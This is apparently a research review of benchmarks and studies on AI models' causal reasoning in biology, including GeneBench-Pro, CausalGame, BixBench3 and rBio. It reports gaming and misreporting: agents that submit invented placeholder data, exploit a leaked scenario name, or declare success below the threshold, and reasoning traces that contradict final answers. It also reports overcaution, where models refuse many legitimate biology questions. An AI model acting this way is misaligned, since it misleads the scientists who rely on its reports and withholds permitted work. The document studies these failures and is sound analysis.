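Here h(t) is the death rate at time t among patients still alive, and h₀(t) is the baseline rate. A(t) is 1 when the drug is active and 0 otherwise, and X stands for other factors such as age. The drug multiplies the death rate by exp(β₁). An ordinary Cox model either includes the biomarker in X or leaves it out, so it has the same two problems as the comparisons above.

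GPT-5.5 fitted an ordinary Cox model. It correctly counted the drug as active only from 90 days after the start of treatment, and it adjusted for genotype, initial severity, age and sex. But it didn't address the feedback between the biomarker and treatment. GPT-5.6 Sol did, in four steps:

1. It excluded 818 patients who had already been taking the drug. Patients who died or stopped treatment early are missing from such a group, so including it can make a drug look better than it is.
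2. It estimated each patient's probability of starting the drug at each point in time, based on their initial characteristics and current biomarker.
3. It used these probabilities to calculate a weight for each patient.
4. It fitted a Cox model to the weighted data, with the same 90-day delay. In this method, the biomarker affects the result only through the weights.

With several decisions over time, the weight is a product:

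w = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | past treatment, initial characteristics) ÷ P(Aₖ | past treatment, initial characteristics, current biomarker)

Aₖ is the treatment the patient received at time k. The numerator keeps the weights from getting too large. If it were 1, a patient whose treatment had a 25% probability at each of ten times in a row would count as 4¹⁰ patients, or about a million.

The method works only if the files record everything that influenced both the treatment decisions and survival, and if every kind of patient had some chance of receiving either treatment. The developers of a simulation can ensure that both conditions hold, but an analyst with hospital records has to assume them. Solving this problem therefore shows that a model can choose and apply the method, but not that it can tell when real data are unsuitable for it.

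### Noticing a problem and acting on it

GPT-5.5 detected that patients started the drug at different times and that the drug took 90 days to work. It changed how it recorded treatment but kept a standard method that could not handle the feedback. Li and Ho found this pattern in many failures and call it the notice-act gap. The agent detects a warning sign in the data but treats it as a data-cleaning problem and doesn't account for its implications in the rest of the analysis.

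In another problem, the models had to estimate how a gene variant affects the amount of a protein. The laboratory measured the protein through six of its fragments (peptides), two of which respond to the variant differently from the other four. GPT-5.5 corrected the measurements for differences between laboratory plates but then averaged all six peptides. GPT-5.6 Sol found the two inconsistent peptides and left them out. If, for example, the four reliable peptides rose by 0.5 units per copy of the variant and the other two fell by 0.1, the average of all six would be a rise of 0.3, which is 40% too low.

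Li and Ho conclude that stronger models improved less at noticing problems than at acting on them. This is plausible, but they based it on reading selected runs and didn't count how often each kind of failure occurred. They also relied on the models' own summaries of their reasoning, which may not describe what led to an answer. A direct test would be to tell the agent about the problem in the data and see whether it then chose the right method. The hints in CausalPitfalls come close to this. When the question named the confounder and told o4-mini to adjust for it, the model still earned only 57% of the points when using code, so noticing the problem was not its only difficulty.

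### Later scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a pass rate of 37.1% on GeneBench-Pro for the new model. The same table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, up from 28.7% in June. OpenAI labels the later test "v13", so the problems or the settings may have changed. The two September figures are therefore the fairest comparison, and they show an improvement of about 5 points. OpenAI left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions, and gave no score for Claude Opus 5.

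There is still little independent evidence on GeneBench-Pro. OpenAI said in *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* that it would give 50 of the problems to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have published any results as of early October 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* doesn't list GeneBench-Pro among the nine tests in its main index. When OpenAI ran those 50 problems itself, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 16.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 4.8%. Both scores are well below the models' overall pass rates because the benchmark's developers favoured difficult problems for this set. An independent score of around 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore agree with OpenAI's results.

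### BioMysteryBench

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions that specialists wrote about real biological datasets. One asks which gene researchers knocked out, based on RNA from altered and normal cells. Others ask which organ a set of cells came from, which two samples came from the parents of a third sample's donor, or which virus infected a patient. The answers come from known facts about the experiment or from a separate laboratory test, so they don't depend on one scientist's interpretation. Claude can install software and consult biological databases, and only its final answer is graded.

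Up to five experts attempted each of the 99 questions. Of these, 76 were solved by at least one expert, and the other 23 by none. Question writers had to show that the data contain the answer, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it from scratch.

The table combines scores from Anthropic and from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. Each score is an average over five attempts per question.

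| Model | Solved by an expert (76) | Not solved by any expert (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 23.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.8% | 5.2% |

Anthropic concludes that current models perform about as well as experts and outperform the expert panels on some of the hardest questions. A selection effect weakens the second claim. The 23 questions are in the hard set because the panel failed on them, so the panel's score on them is zero by definition, and any model that solves one does better. A new panel of experts would probably solve some too. A fair comparison would test the models and a new panel on the same questions.

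The five attempts also show how reliably Opus 4.6 solved the questions it got right at least once. The table shows the share of these questions that it solved almost every time and the share that it solved only once or twice.

| Opus 4.6 | Solved 4 or 5 times | Solved once or twice |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by an expert | 86% | 9% |
| Not solved by any expert | 44% | 44% |

On the easier questions, Opus 4.6 usually either had a method that worked or failed every time. On the hard ones, nearly half of its successes were on questions it usually got wrong. A biologist who asks once can't tell a reliable answer from a lucky one, but asking several times would help. The figures for the hard questions are rough because they imply that Opus 4.6 solved only nine, four in each column and one in between. Claude Mythos Preview did this analysis, and Anthropic's researchers judged it sound.

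Opus 4.6 often recognized patterns that human experts would have looked up in a database. When it was unsure, it tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on. Its knowledge helped on many questions, though Anthropic describes one where that knowledge led Claude to the wrong answer.

BioMysteryBench mainly tests whether models can identify things from data, and many of its questions aren't causal. The knockout question is causal, because the model has to infer a cause from its effects. But the researchers altered the gene deliberately, so the model doesn't have to account for doctors choosing whom to treat. This may be one reason why Claude's scores on BioMysteryBench are so much higher than any model's on GeneBench-Pro. Another is that a second method can often expose a wrong identification, while the wrong survival model produces a believable number and no error message.

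OpenAI and Anthropic each evaluated their own models on tests they had built, so both have an interest in the results. CompBioBench, a similar test from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, provides some outside support for Anthropic's results. It has 100 tasks that use synthetic data or real data with the identifying labels removed or scrambled. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81% of them overall and 69% of the hardest. Another outside test, in LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?*, used long analyses of spatial biology, which measures where in a tissue genes are active. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.9%, Claude Opus 5 25.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 11.1%. So GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Opus 4.8 on GeneBench-Pro is probably not due only to OpenAI's choice of problems.

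## What happens when they carry out whole studies?

The tests in the previous section started from data that somebody else had collected. In a whole study, an agent may also choose the hypothesis and design the experiment, so it can make a causal mistake before it has any data to analyse.

Suppose an agent wants to know why some cancer cells survive a drug. In published data, it finds that gene A is more active in resistant tumours, and it hypothesizes that A protects the cells. In fact A does nothing. A fifth of the cells are in a stressed state that makes them harder to kill and also tends to switch A on. Half of the stressed cells survive the drug, compared with a tenth of the others, and A is on in 90% of the stressed cells and 10% of the others. The agent then continues as follows:

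1. **Experiment.** It treats 1,000 cells with the drug and measures A in the survivors.
2. **Analysis.** A was on in 26% of the cells before treatment and is on in 54% of the survivors, a highly significant difference.
3. **Conclusion.** It reports that A causes resistance and proposes a drug that blocks A.

The measurements and the arithmetic are correct. The experiment can't expose the mistake because it only measures the original association again, and repeating it with a million cells would make the agent more confident in the same wrong conclusion. Silencing A before adding the drug would have exposed the mistake, since 18% of the cells would have survived whether or not A was silenced. An agent that chose the experiment with the most expected information, as in the EDB-Bio study, would choose that test only if it gave some probability to an explanation other than A.

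### Four steps at 90%

If a study has four steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all four right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), provided the errors are independent.

Mistakes at different steps may well not be independent. If each of four steps goes right in 90% of studies, the share of studies with no mistakes could be anywhere from 60%, if no study contains two mistakes, to 90%, if the mistakes always occur together. Mistakes probably cluster to some extent, because a study of an obscure gene is hard at every step. For example, an agent might be 99% reliable at each step of easy studies and 81% reliable at each step of hard ones. If half of the studies are easy, it averages 90% per step. If mistakes are also independent within each group, it completes 96% of the easy studies and 43% of the hard ones without a mistake, or about 70% overall.

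Agents can also correct their mistakes. If a final check repaired half of the flawed studies in the first example, 83% of all the studies would end up right. But rerunning the analysis exposes a coding error more easily than a bad hypothesis. In the example of gene A, every later step is consistent with the hypothesis, so rerunning the analysis would not reveal the error.

### CausalGame

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents avoid causal mistakes when they design the experiments themselves. It earned an oral presentation at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents design simulated military drones, so the study isn't a test of biology.

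An agent divides protection among seven parts of a drone, such as the engine, the wing and the antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches and change the design for each batch, but it sees the damage only on drones that return. It then submits a final design and a short report explaining the choice. The researchers test the final design on 1,000 drones. Hidden equations determine which drones survive, so the researchers can calculate the best possible design.

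In one family of scenarios, storms break antennas, and a working antenna sends a signal that helps the enemy find the drone. Suppose storms break half of the antennas, and the enemy destroys 60% of the drones with a working antenna and 20% of the others. Two-thirds of the returning drones then have a broken antenna. An agent that sees this damage may choose to strengthen the antenna. But survival would fall from 60% to 40% if every antenna withstood the storms, and rise to 80% if every antenna broke.

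In the other family, electromagnetic interference destroys drones and is strongest at low altitude, so altitude itself appears to matter. The MBZUAI-led *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) compares this with William Farr's mistake in 1850s London. Farr found that cholera deaths fell with elevation and concluded that altitude protected people, but the real cause was contaminated water on lower ground.

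Biologists face similar problems. In a CRISPRi screen, cells that die because an essential gene was silenced are never sequenced, so the cells that are sequenced are disproportionately those in which the silencing was weak.

| Method | Drones that survive |
|---|---|
| Submit the starting design unchanged | 49.0% |
| Choose a design at random | 52.0% |
| Send out ten random designs, then let a language model analyse the results | 57.5% |
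| Best of 30 language models (Claude Opus 4.5) | 68.0% |
| Usual threshold for a win | 75% |
| Best possible design | 78–85% |

More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest. The models tested are at least a generation behind the current ones, so the scores are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The best possible design is a demanding standard, because calculating it requires the hidden equations. If two designs have true survival rates of 68% and 82%, and an agent tries each on 100 drones, the standard error of the measured difference is about 6 percentage points. That one comparison uses the whole budget of 200 drones. An agent that instead tries ten designs on 20 drones each can easily pick the wrong one by chance, unless it has a good hypothesis about which differences matter.

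### Going through the motions

The agents' reports are better evidence of whether they found the cause. Language models graded each session out of 16 points, 11 of them for causal reasoning, which meant identifying the hidden mechanism, avoiding the trap and explaining the chain of causes. Chen and colleagues write that only 5–7% of sessions received credit for this. By a looser count, they place 24% of the agent sessions in a group that showed at least some causal reasoning, but even that group earned only 7.6% of the causal points. MBZUAI adds that the five models with the best reports scored close to the maximum for experimental design and use of data, but close to zero for causal reasoning.

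Some points may be missing because the reports were short; an agent could understand the mechanism without describing every link. The designs provide a check on the agents' understanding that doesn't depend on the graders. In about 10% of 504 sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent found a suitably low level of antenna protection and then submitted a much higher one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with a protection level of 5 but submitted a design with 10. An agent that knew why the low level worked would have had little reason to abandon it.

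In 74% of the sessions, the agent tried at most two settings for at least one part. This is weaker evidence of a failure, because a careful experimenter also holds some parts fixed while varying others.

Agents that understand the mechanism seem less likely to be misled by luck. Among sessions where 75–85% of the drones survived during exploration, survival rose by 3.0 percentage points in the final test for those with credit on all three causal criteria and fell by 4.5 points for the others. A design that does well by chance in a small batch will usually do worse in a large one, and agents that understood the cause had a reason besides the batch result to choose their design. But few sessions earned full causal credit, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

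There is also some evidence that an early mistake grows over several rounds. With biased data, agents averaged 63.8% survival, while models that received all the data at once and answered in a single turn averaged 65.4%. Without the bias, agents averaged 72.5% and single-turn models 72.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that biased early observations lead agents to choose biased designs, which then produce more biased data. The figures fit this explanation, but the bias lowered agents' average survival by only 1.5 points more than it did for single-turn models, and the two groups also differed in their tools and instructions.

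Some agents got good results without studying the drones. In early runs, the software revealed the scenario's hidden name, and in one case an agent worked out from the name that conditions would change before the final test. In trials with this leak, knowing the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 points. The researchers fixed the leak before collecting the main results. In 39 sessions, agents declared success for designs well below the winning threshold.

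### Realistic tasks for biologists

Several tests in biology cover larger parts of a real study than CausalGame does, though none is as well controlled. One is *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), which OpenAI announced in June 2026. It has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. The tasks include interpreting data, designing experiments and judging whether a result matters for patients, and take four steps of reasoning on average. The model has one attempt at each task and may search the internet.

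Each task has a scoring guide with about 25 items, and a model passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

| Model | Tasks passed | Mean share of points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 36.1% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.7% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.7% | 47.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 13.0% | 39.9% |

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's specialized model for the life sciences, so the best result for a general-purpose model is 25.7%. There were 171 tasks that none of the five models ever passed. GPT-Rosalind did worse on tasks with attached files or links, passing 28.1% of them, compared with 45.1% of the tasks that consisted only of text.

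The gap between the two columns of scores shows that a response can be partly right and still fail. In one task, the model receives measurements of gene activity at spots across a slice of a cervical tumour. It has to sort the spots into four groups, identify which are tumour, and recommend one or two targeted drugs. A mistake in the sorting would make the later steps unreliable, because the choice of drug depends on which proteins the tumour spots make and the other spots don't.

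The scoring guide for this task gives 37 of its 76 points for naming suitable targets and drugs, which a model could in principle recall from the literature on cervical cancer. A response could therefore get about half the points without correctly analysing this patient's tumour. It would fail, but it would raise the model's mean score. On each of 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind averaged at least half the points but had a pass rate below 20%.

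LifeSciBench covers much more than causal reasoning, so 36.1% doesn't measure how often the models get causes right. OpenAI built both the test and the model that ranked first, although 453 outside experts reviewed the tasks and nearly all said the tasks were realistic.

A study can go wrong even earlier, when someone first looks at a result. Suppose a biologist silences gene A and sees no change in protein B. If a control measurement shows that protein A is still present, the silencing failed. An agent that misses this will record a false "no effect" that no later statistical test can correct.

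OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a test of this skill with 100 tasks that require agents to interpret raw data from routine laboratory work. It uses raw data because everyday work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, while most earlier tests used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short. Careful reading of raw results would prevent the mistake about protein B, but it would not help with gene A in the drug example, where every measurement was right.

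### Repeating published studies

*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out the entire analysis behind a published paper. Edison Scientific, which also made EDB-Bio, released it in August 2026. It has 20 tasks, each based on one computational biology paper. The agent receives the raw data (67 gigabytes on average), the research objective and a general plan of the methods. It must produce 4 to 14 results, such as a table of differentially expressed genes, and a program compares them with the published versions.

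The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models, at 0.48, meaning it reproduced about half of the results in an average task. By mid-October, the table in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) listed 20 models, led by Gemini 4 Argon at 0.523, with GPT-6 Astra at 0.492. Gemini 4 Argon's lead of 0.04 over GPT-5.6 Sol is less than one task's worth of results, so it may be due to chance.

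BixBench3 also measures how errors build up, which few studies do. Averaged over the 13 models, agents reproduced 30% of the results that come directly from the raw data and 24% of those that require three or more stages of analysis. If each stage had an independent 30% chance of success, agents would have reproduced less than 3% of the later results (0.3³), so failures were evidently far from independent. Most likely, some runs failed from the start, while others that began well mostly continued well. A late result can also be right despite an early error, because a few wrong gene counts may not change which pathways stand out. The two averages come from different sets of results, so the decline from 30% to 24% is only a rough measure of how errors build up.

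A language model reviewed each run for failures. Agents stopped early about twice as often in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs, and kept retrying the same failed step 2.2 times as often. In the 65 highest-scoring runs, only one agent stopped early and none kept retrying a failed step. The reviewing model had the scores before it looked for failures, which may have made it more likely to report them in low-scoring runs.

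Some agents also produced synthetic or placeholder data in place of real results, and this too was more common in low-scoring runs. Koch doesn't say whether these agents disclosed it. For a biologist, invented data is worse than an agent that quits, because missing output is easy to notice, but the next stage of the analysis will run on an invented table without an error and produce a conclusion from it.

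A high score on BixBench3 would not show whether an agent can reason about causes, because the scientist supplies the question and the methods. If the original analysis left out a confounder, an agent that leaves it out too will match the published results and get full marks. GeneBench-Pro is the better test of causal reasoning because OpenAI gave agents no method.

### A better cloning protocol

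Language models have also contributed to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. Cloning here means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier that cells will copy. The model proposed changes to the protocol, scientists at the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio carried them out, and the model used the results to propose further changes, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025).

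This is a causal result, because people changed the protocol and measured what happened. It is good evidence that GPT-5 can suggest useful interventions, though the size of the gain depends on the quality of the original protocol. It is weaker evidence that the model knew why its changes worked, because each round of experiments showed which changes helped, and a wrong explanation could still lead to a better protocol. The setting was also much easier than CausalGame, since the scientists could measure the failures as well as the successes.

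### The enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a more open-ended success. Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agent sessions searched a DNA database for roughly 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

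One of the 20 came from viruses that infect bacteria. An agent identified a second gene, of unknown function, and a row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for the enzyme. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They found that during infection the virus makes large amounts of RNA, in separate pieces, from the repeats. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, in which bacteria use RNA from a row of repeats to recognize invading viruses.

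Other researchers had already described the enzyme in 2021, in a virus called MarsHill, but they hadn't mentioned the repeats or the second gene, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). Anthropic also tested how easily seven of its models could find the repeats. When the prompt contained the DNA itself, the four most capable models found them in at least 90% of attempts. When the same DNA was in files that the model could examine with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. In 39% of those attempts, the model never read a stretch long enough to include more than one repeat.

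Four days after the announcement, The New York Times published an objection from Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen. In The Irish Times' version, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek*, the team had studied the system for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, but had not yet published its findings. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly with the help of his team's work.

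Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input. Mestre's work is unpublished, so the first point doesn't answer him. The second would, but outsiders can't check it.

Both groups may have found the system independently. The 90% detection rate makes this more plausible, because it suggests a capable model can detect the repeats in the sequence without a hint. Infobae reports that a team including Stanford researchers found similar repeats beside another family of enzymes, using a model trained only on DNA. But all seven models in the detection test were Anthropic's own, so the test can't rule out that they had learned from the same conversations. A test on artificial DNA with a similar layout could distinguish between the two explanations, since nobody would have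 discussed that sequence with Claude.

Even if Claude had no help, one success is weak evidence of how reliable it is. Anthropic announced the candidate that looked most interesting. To estimate how often Claude's leads are worth following, a biologist would need to know what happened to the other 19 and how many good candidates the agents rejected.

The case also isn't evidence of causal insight, because Claude noticed only that certain pieces of DNA occur side by side. This association suggests that they work together but doesn't show what they do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". The evidence doesn't yet support this. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that the resemblance to CRISPR is structural, and that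 the experiments haven't established that the RNA pieces interact with the enzyme.

To learn what ART does, researchers could disable the enzyme, the second gene and the repeats one at a time and see how the virus changes. If Claude predicted those results before anyone ran the experiments, and explained why one of the three could not replace another, that would be evidence that it understood the cause.

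## What makes their answers more reliable?

Developers can train a model to agree with experimental results, and users can check its answers against outside evidence. Better tools alone improve answers to causal questions only slightly. Running code raised the average score on CausalPitfalls by only two points, because code can run correctly and still carry out the wrong analysis.

### Training against a simulated cell

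Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, works well in mathematics, where a program can check each answer. Checking an answer in biology usually takes an experiment. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative trained a model called rBio by replacing the experiment with a program that predicts its result.

One training question asks whether silencing the gene AARS in HepG2 liver cancer cells is likely to change the activity of ATAD2B. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Reasoning with cells* explains that the reward is proportional to the chance that the answer is right, so if the simulator puts the probability at 0.7, a yes earns 0.7 and a no earns 0.3. If the language model answers yes three times and no once, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.17. The training program subtracts the mean from each reward and divides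 by the standard deviation, which gives each yes +0.58 and the no −1.73. It then adjusts the model to make yes more likely.

The division removes most of the simulator's uncertainty. With the simulator's reward alone, the final scores would have been the same if it had given 0.99 instead of 0.7. The reward also includes points for correct formatting and for mentioning the genes, so a more confident simulator has more effect on the scores when the four answers differ in those respects. But the model gets the highest reward by always giving the likelier answer. It doesn't learn to state a probability, whereas Ibis0 did when its reward was the Brier score.

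The simulator in the main test was a neural network with only two layers. The researchers fitted it to measured results from three of PerturbQA's cell lines and used its predictions for the fourth as rewards to train rBio. Training rBio therefore required no experiments on the target cells, only the experiments on other cells used to fit the simulator.

The table gives results for predicting whether a gene changes, across all four cell lines. F1 combines the share of real effects that a model finds with the share of its predicted effects that are real, and a perfect score is 1.

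| Method | F1 | Real effects found | Non-effects recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 0.231 | 52.9% | 51.5% |
| SUMMER | 0.695 | 62.6% | 97.2% |
| rBio, simulated results | 0.669 | 80.7% | 90.2% |
| rBio, simulated results, step-by-step prompt | 0.714 | 87.3% | 90.6% |
| rBio, real results | 0.750 | 82.7% | 93.9% |
| rBio, real results, step-by-step prompt | 0.786 | 87.2% | 94.3% |

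These are large gains for such a small model. Whether rBio is more useful than SUMMER depends on how rare effects are. rBio trained on simulated results finds more of the real effects than SUMMER, but it also more often predicts an effect where there is none. Only 2% of pairs had an effect among the cancer genes in Newsham and colleagues' test. If both models' error rates stayed the same there, about 14% of rBio's predicted effects would be real, compared with 31% of SUMMER's.

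The scores also pool all the questions, which makes them hard to interpret. Istrate and colleagues report an AUROC of around 0.9 for models trained on real results and suggest that this reflects general reasoning. But Yuan and colleagues scored even higher on the pooled K562 questions by simply counting how often each gene responds, so the models may have learned little more than those frequencies. Scoring each gene separately would show whether they did learn more.

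If the simulator rewards a wrong answer, training pushes the language model towards that answer. Random mistakes may partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but systematic ones will not. For example, a simulator fitted to cells with working p53 could keep rewarding a p53 response in K562 cells, which lack working p53. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative acknowledges that uncertain rewards can produce an inaccurate model, and says it checked for this by comparing rBio with untrained language models. That comparison shows whether training helped on average, but not which of the simulator's mistakes rBio learned. A better test would add known errors to the simulator and see whether rBio repeats them.

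The drop in F1 from 0.750 with real results to 0.669 with simulated ones is a rough measure of how much the simulator's mistakes hurt performance. It overstates the harm, because the model trained on real results had also seen data from the target cells. With a fifth of the training data, the two kinds of reward did about equally well (0.578 and 0.588), and mixing them raised F1 to 0.648. A simulator therefore seems most useful as a supplement when measurements are scarce.

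### Training on curated questions

Another approach is to train models on questions whose answers are already known. In *OwkinZero*, Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025) at Owkin, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, built more than 300,000 such questions in eight sets. The questions cover, for example, which of two genes will change if a drug blocks a given protein, or which pathway a drug will affect most. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on seven of the sets. They kept the eighth, about where on a protein a drug could best bind, to test whether the training carried over. The table gives accuracy in percent.

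| Model | Effect of blocking a protein | Pathway a drug affects most | Binding sites (not in training) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 52.9 | 72.6 | 52.3 |
| o3-mini | 51.0 | 52.4 | 80.0 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.5 | 46.1 | 70.0 | 60.3 |
| OwkinZero-8B | 99.2 | 79.7 | 55.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.9 | 45.2 | 78.3 | 60.2 |
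| OwkinZero-32B | 98.1 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 78.4 |

The averages slightly understate the accuracy of the two OpenAI models. These models refused many questions about drug targets for safety reasons, and Bigaud and colleagues counted each refusal as a mistake. Without the drug-target questions, o3-mini averages 61.4% and OwkinZero-32B 77.9%, so most of the gap between them remains.

On the set left out of training, both OwkinZero models did worse than the Qwen models they came from, the smaller one by 14.5 points. But training on a single set sometimes improved results on another. A model trained only on the effects of blocking proteins improved from 71% to 91% at identifying which of two genes is more active, or less active, in a tumour than in the surrounding tissue.

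A model could do well on both experiments by learning to pick the more active or better-known gene, which is a simpler explanation than general biological skill. A gene that is barely active in tumours is unlikely to show a significant difference in either experiment. The 99% accuracy on the effects of blocking proteins also seems too high, given how noisy such experiments are. Bigaud and colleagues kept the genes and drug targets in the test separate from those in training, which rules out simple memorization but not this kind of shortcut.

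The general-purpose models in this comparison are from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show how 2026 models would do on the same questions. On a similar task, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored far below the specially trained PertReasonLM, so newer general-purpose models probably still do worse than specially trained ones on some tasks.

Training also made some of the explanations less trustworthy. The researchers showed another language model only the reasoning trace and asked which answer it supported. For models trained on the mixture of sets, the answer it chose matched their own final answer less often than before training. In one trace, the model found no evidence that inhibiting CHEK1 affects AURKA, concluded that the answer was "B, No", and then answered A. The reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so it didn't penalize this kind of mismatch.

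In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), training on questions from an online CRISPR forum raised accuracy by more than 15%, but some explanations still lacked causal rigour. Rewarding each step of the reasoning might help. *DC-W2S* (2026) describes how to use cheap, imperfect labels to train a model that grades the steps, since having experts check every step is too expensive.

### When to stop training

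How long developers train a model affects how well it handles unfamiliar biology. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar material. One task was to name the disease a DNA variant causes, and the unfamiliar questions involved molecular pathways absent from the training data.

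The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. On familiar pathways, the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from about 68% after one pass through the examples to about 90% after 16. On unfamiliar pathways, it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell back to about 68% by 32. A developer who tested only familiar pathways would therefore have kept training after accuracy on unfamiliar ones began to fall. In a task on choosing drug targets, accuracy on an unfamiliar disease fell by about 18 percentage points from its peak.

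Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss. It added about 5 points on unfamiliar pathways, with most of the gain coming early. With eight passes in total, one to three passes of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked best, reaching about 78% on unfamiliar pathways, compared with 68–71% for fine-tuning alone. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning because each of its passes uses more computing power.

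Fesser and colleagues scored only final answers, so a better score may still come from a shortcut. This is a real concern for the disease task because it is the one task where shuffling the DNA did not change BioReason's accuracy.

### Checking a mechanism against databases

Instead of training a better model, developers can check what an existing one writes. Jang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mechanistic Reasoning in Virtual Cells*, built a system of agents that explains how a drug affects a cell and then tests parts of the explanation. It has five steps:

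1. A program finds the names of drugs, genes and diseases in the question and looks them up in a biomedical knowledge graph, a gene database, PubMed and Wikipedia.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 condenses the results into a report.
3. The same model turns the report into a causal graph. Each node has to be one of 20 permitted actions, such as "binds to" or "regulates expression", with named molecules.
4. Boltz-2, a program that predicts how molecules bind, estimates whether the drug binds the protein that the explanation names. If the score is too low, the system discards the whole explanation.
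5. Another program compares the genes in the explanation with measurements from Tahoe-100M, and deletes any that did not change or that changed in the opposite direction.

The restricted format makes the checks possible because a program can look up whether a named gene's expression fell in a named cell line, while it can't easily test a sentence like "the drug disrupts growth signalling".

Looking things up helped moderately even before the checks. The average binding score was 0.725, compared with 0.657 for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The share of explanations with at least one correct change in gene expression rose from 0.504 to 0.528, but both figures varied by about 0.06 between cell lines, so this gain may be due to chance. This measure also sets a low bar, because an explanation with one correct change and several false ones counts as a success.

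The checks led to far more corrections. Jang and colleagues report that they removed 28.2% of the binding claims as faulty and revised 87.3% of the statements about gene expression. Even after reading a report compiled from four sources, the model was evidently wrong about many of the genes.

The most informative check needs experimental measurements, so for a drug that nobody has tested in the cells of interest, the system has to rely on predicted binding. The filter also keeps claims that it can't check. Even if a drug binds protein P and expression of gene B falls, the effect on B may not pass through P. Jang and colleagues say that their method is not causal discovery from interventions.

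The verified explanations were also useful for training. A small Qwen3 model was better at predicting which genes would respond when it was trained to write an explanation before its answer than when it was trained on the answers alone. Training data need checking only once, so measurements from past experiments can improve predictions about new drugs even though they can't be used to verify those predictions.

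### Does biomedical training help?

Training a model on medical literature seems likely to make it better at judging medical causes. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained this way on 150 reports of patients who had a health problem after receiving a drug or vaccine. The models judged how likely it was that the product had caused the problem.

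In the best combination, a model with 8 billion parameters used the Naranjo scale, a ten-question checklist whose total score rates the drug's role as definite (9 or more), probable (5 to 8), possible (1 to 4) or doubtful (0 or less). The model's final category matched the experts' in 64% of cases. However, Heckmann and colleagues note that 96 of the reports, also 64%, were rated "possible". If those were the experts' ratings, a model that always answered "possible" would have done just as well.

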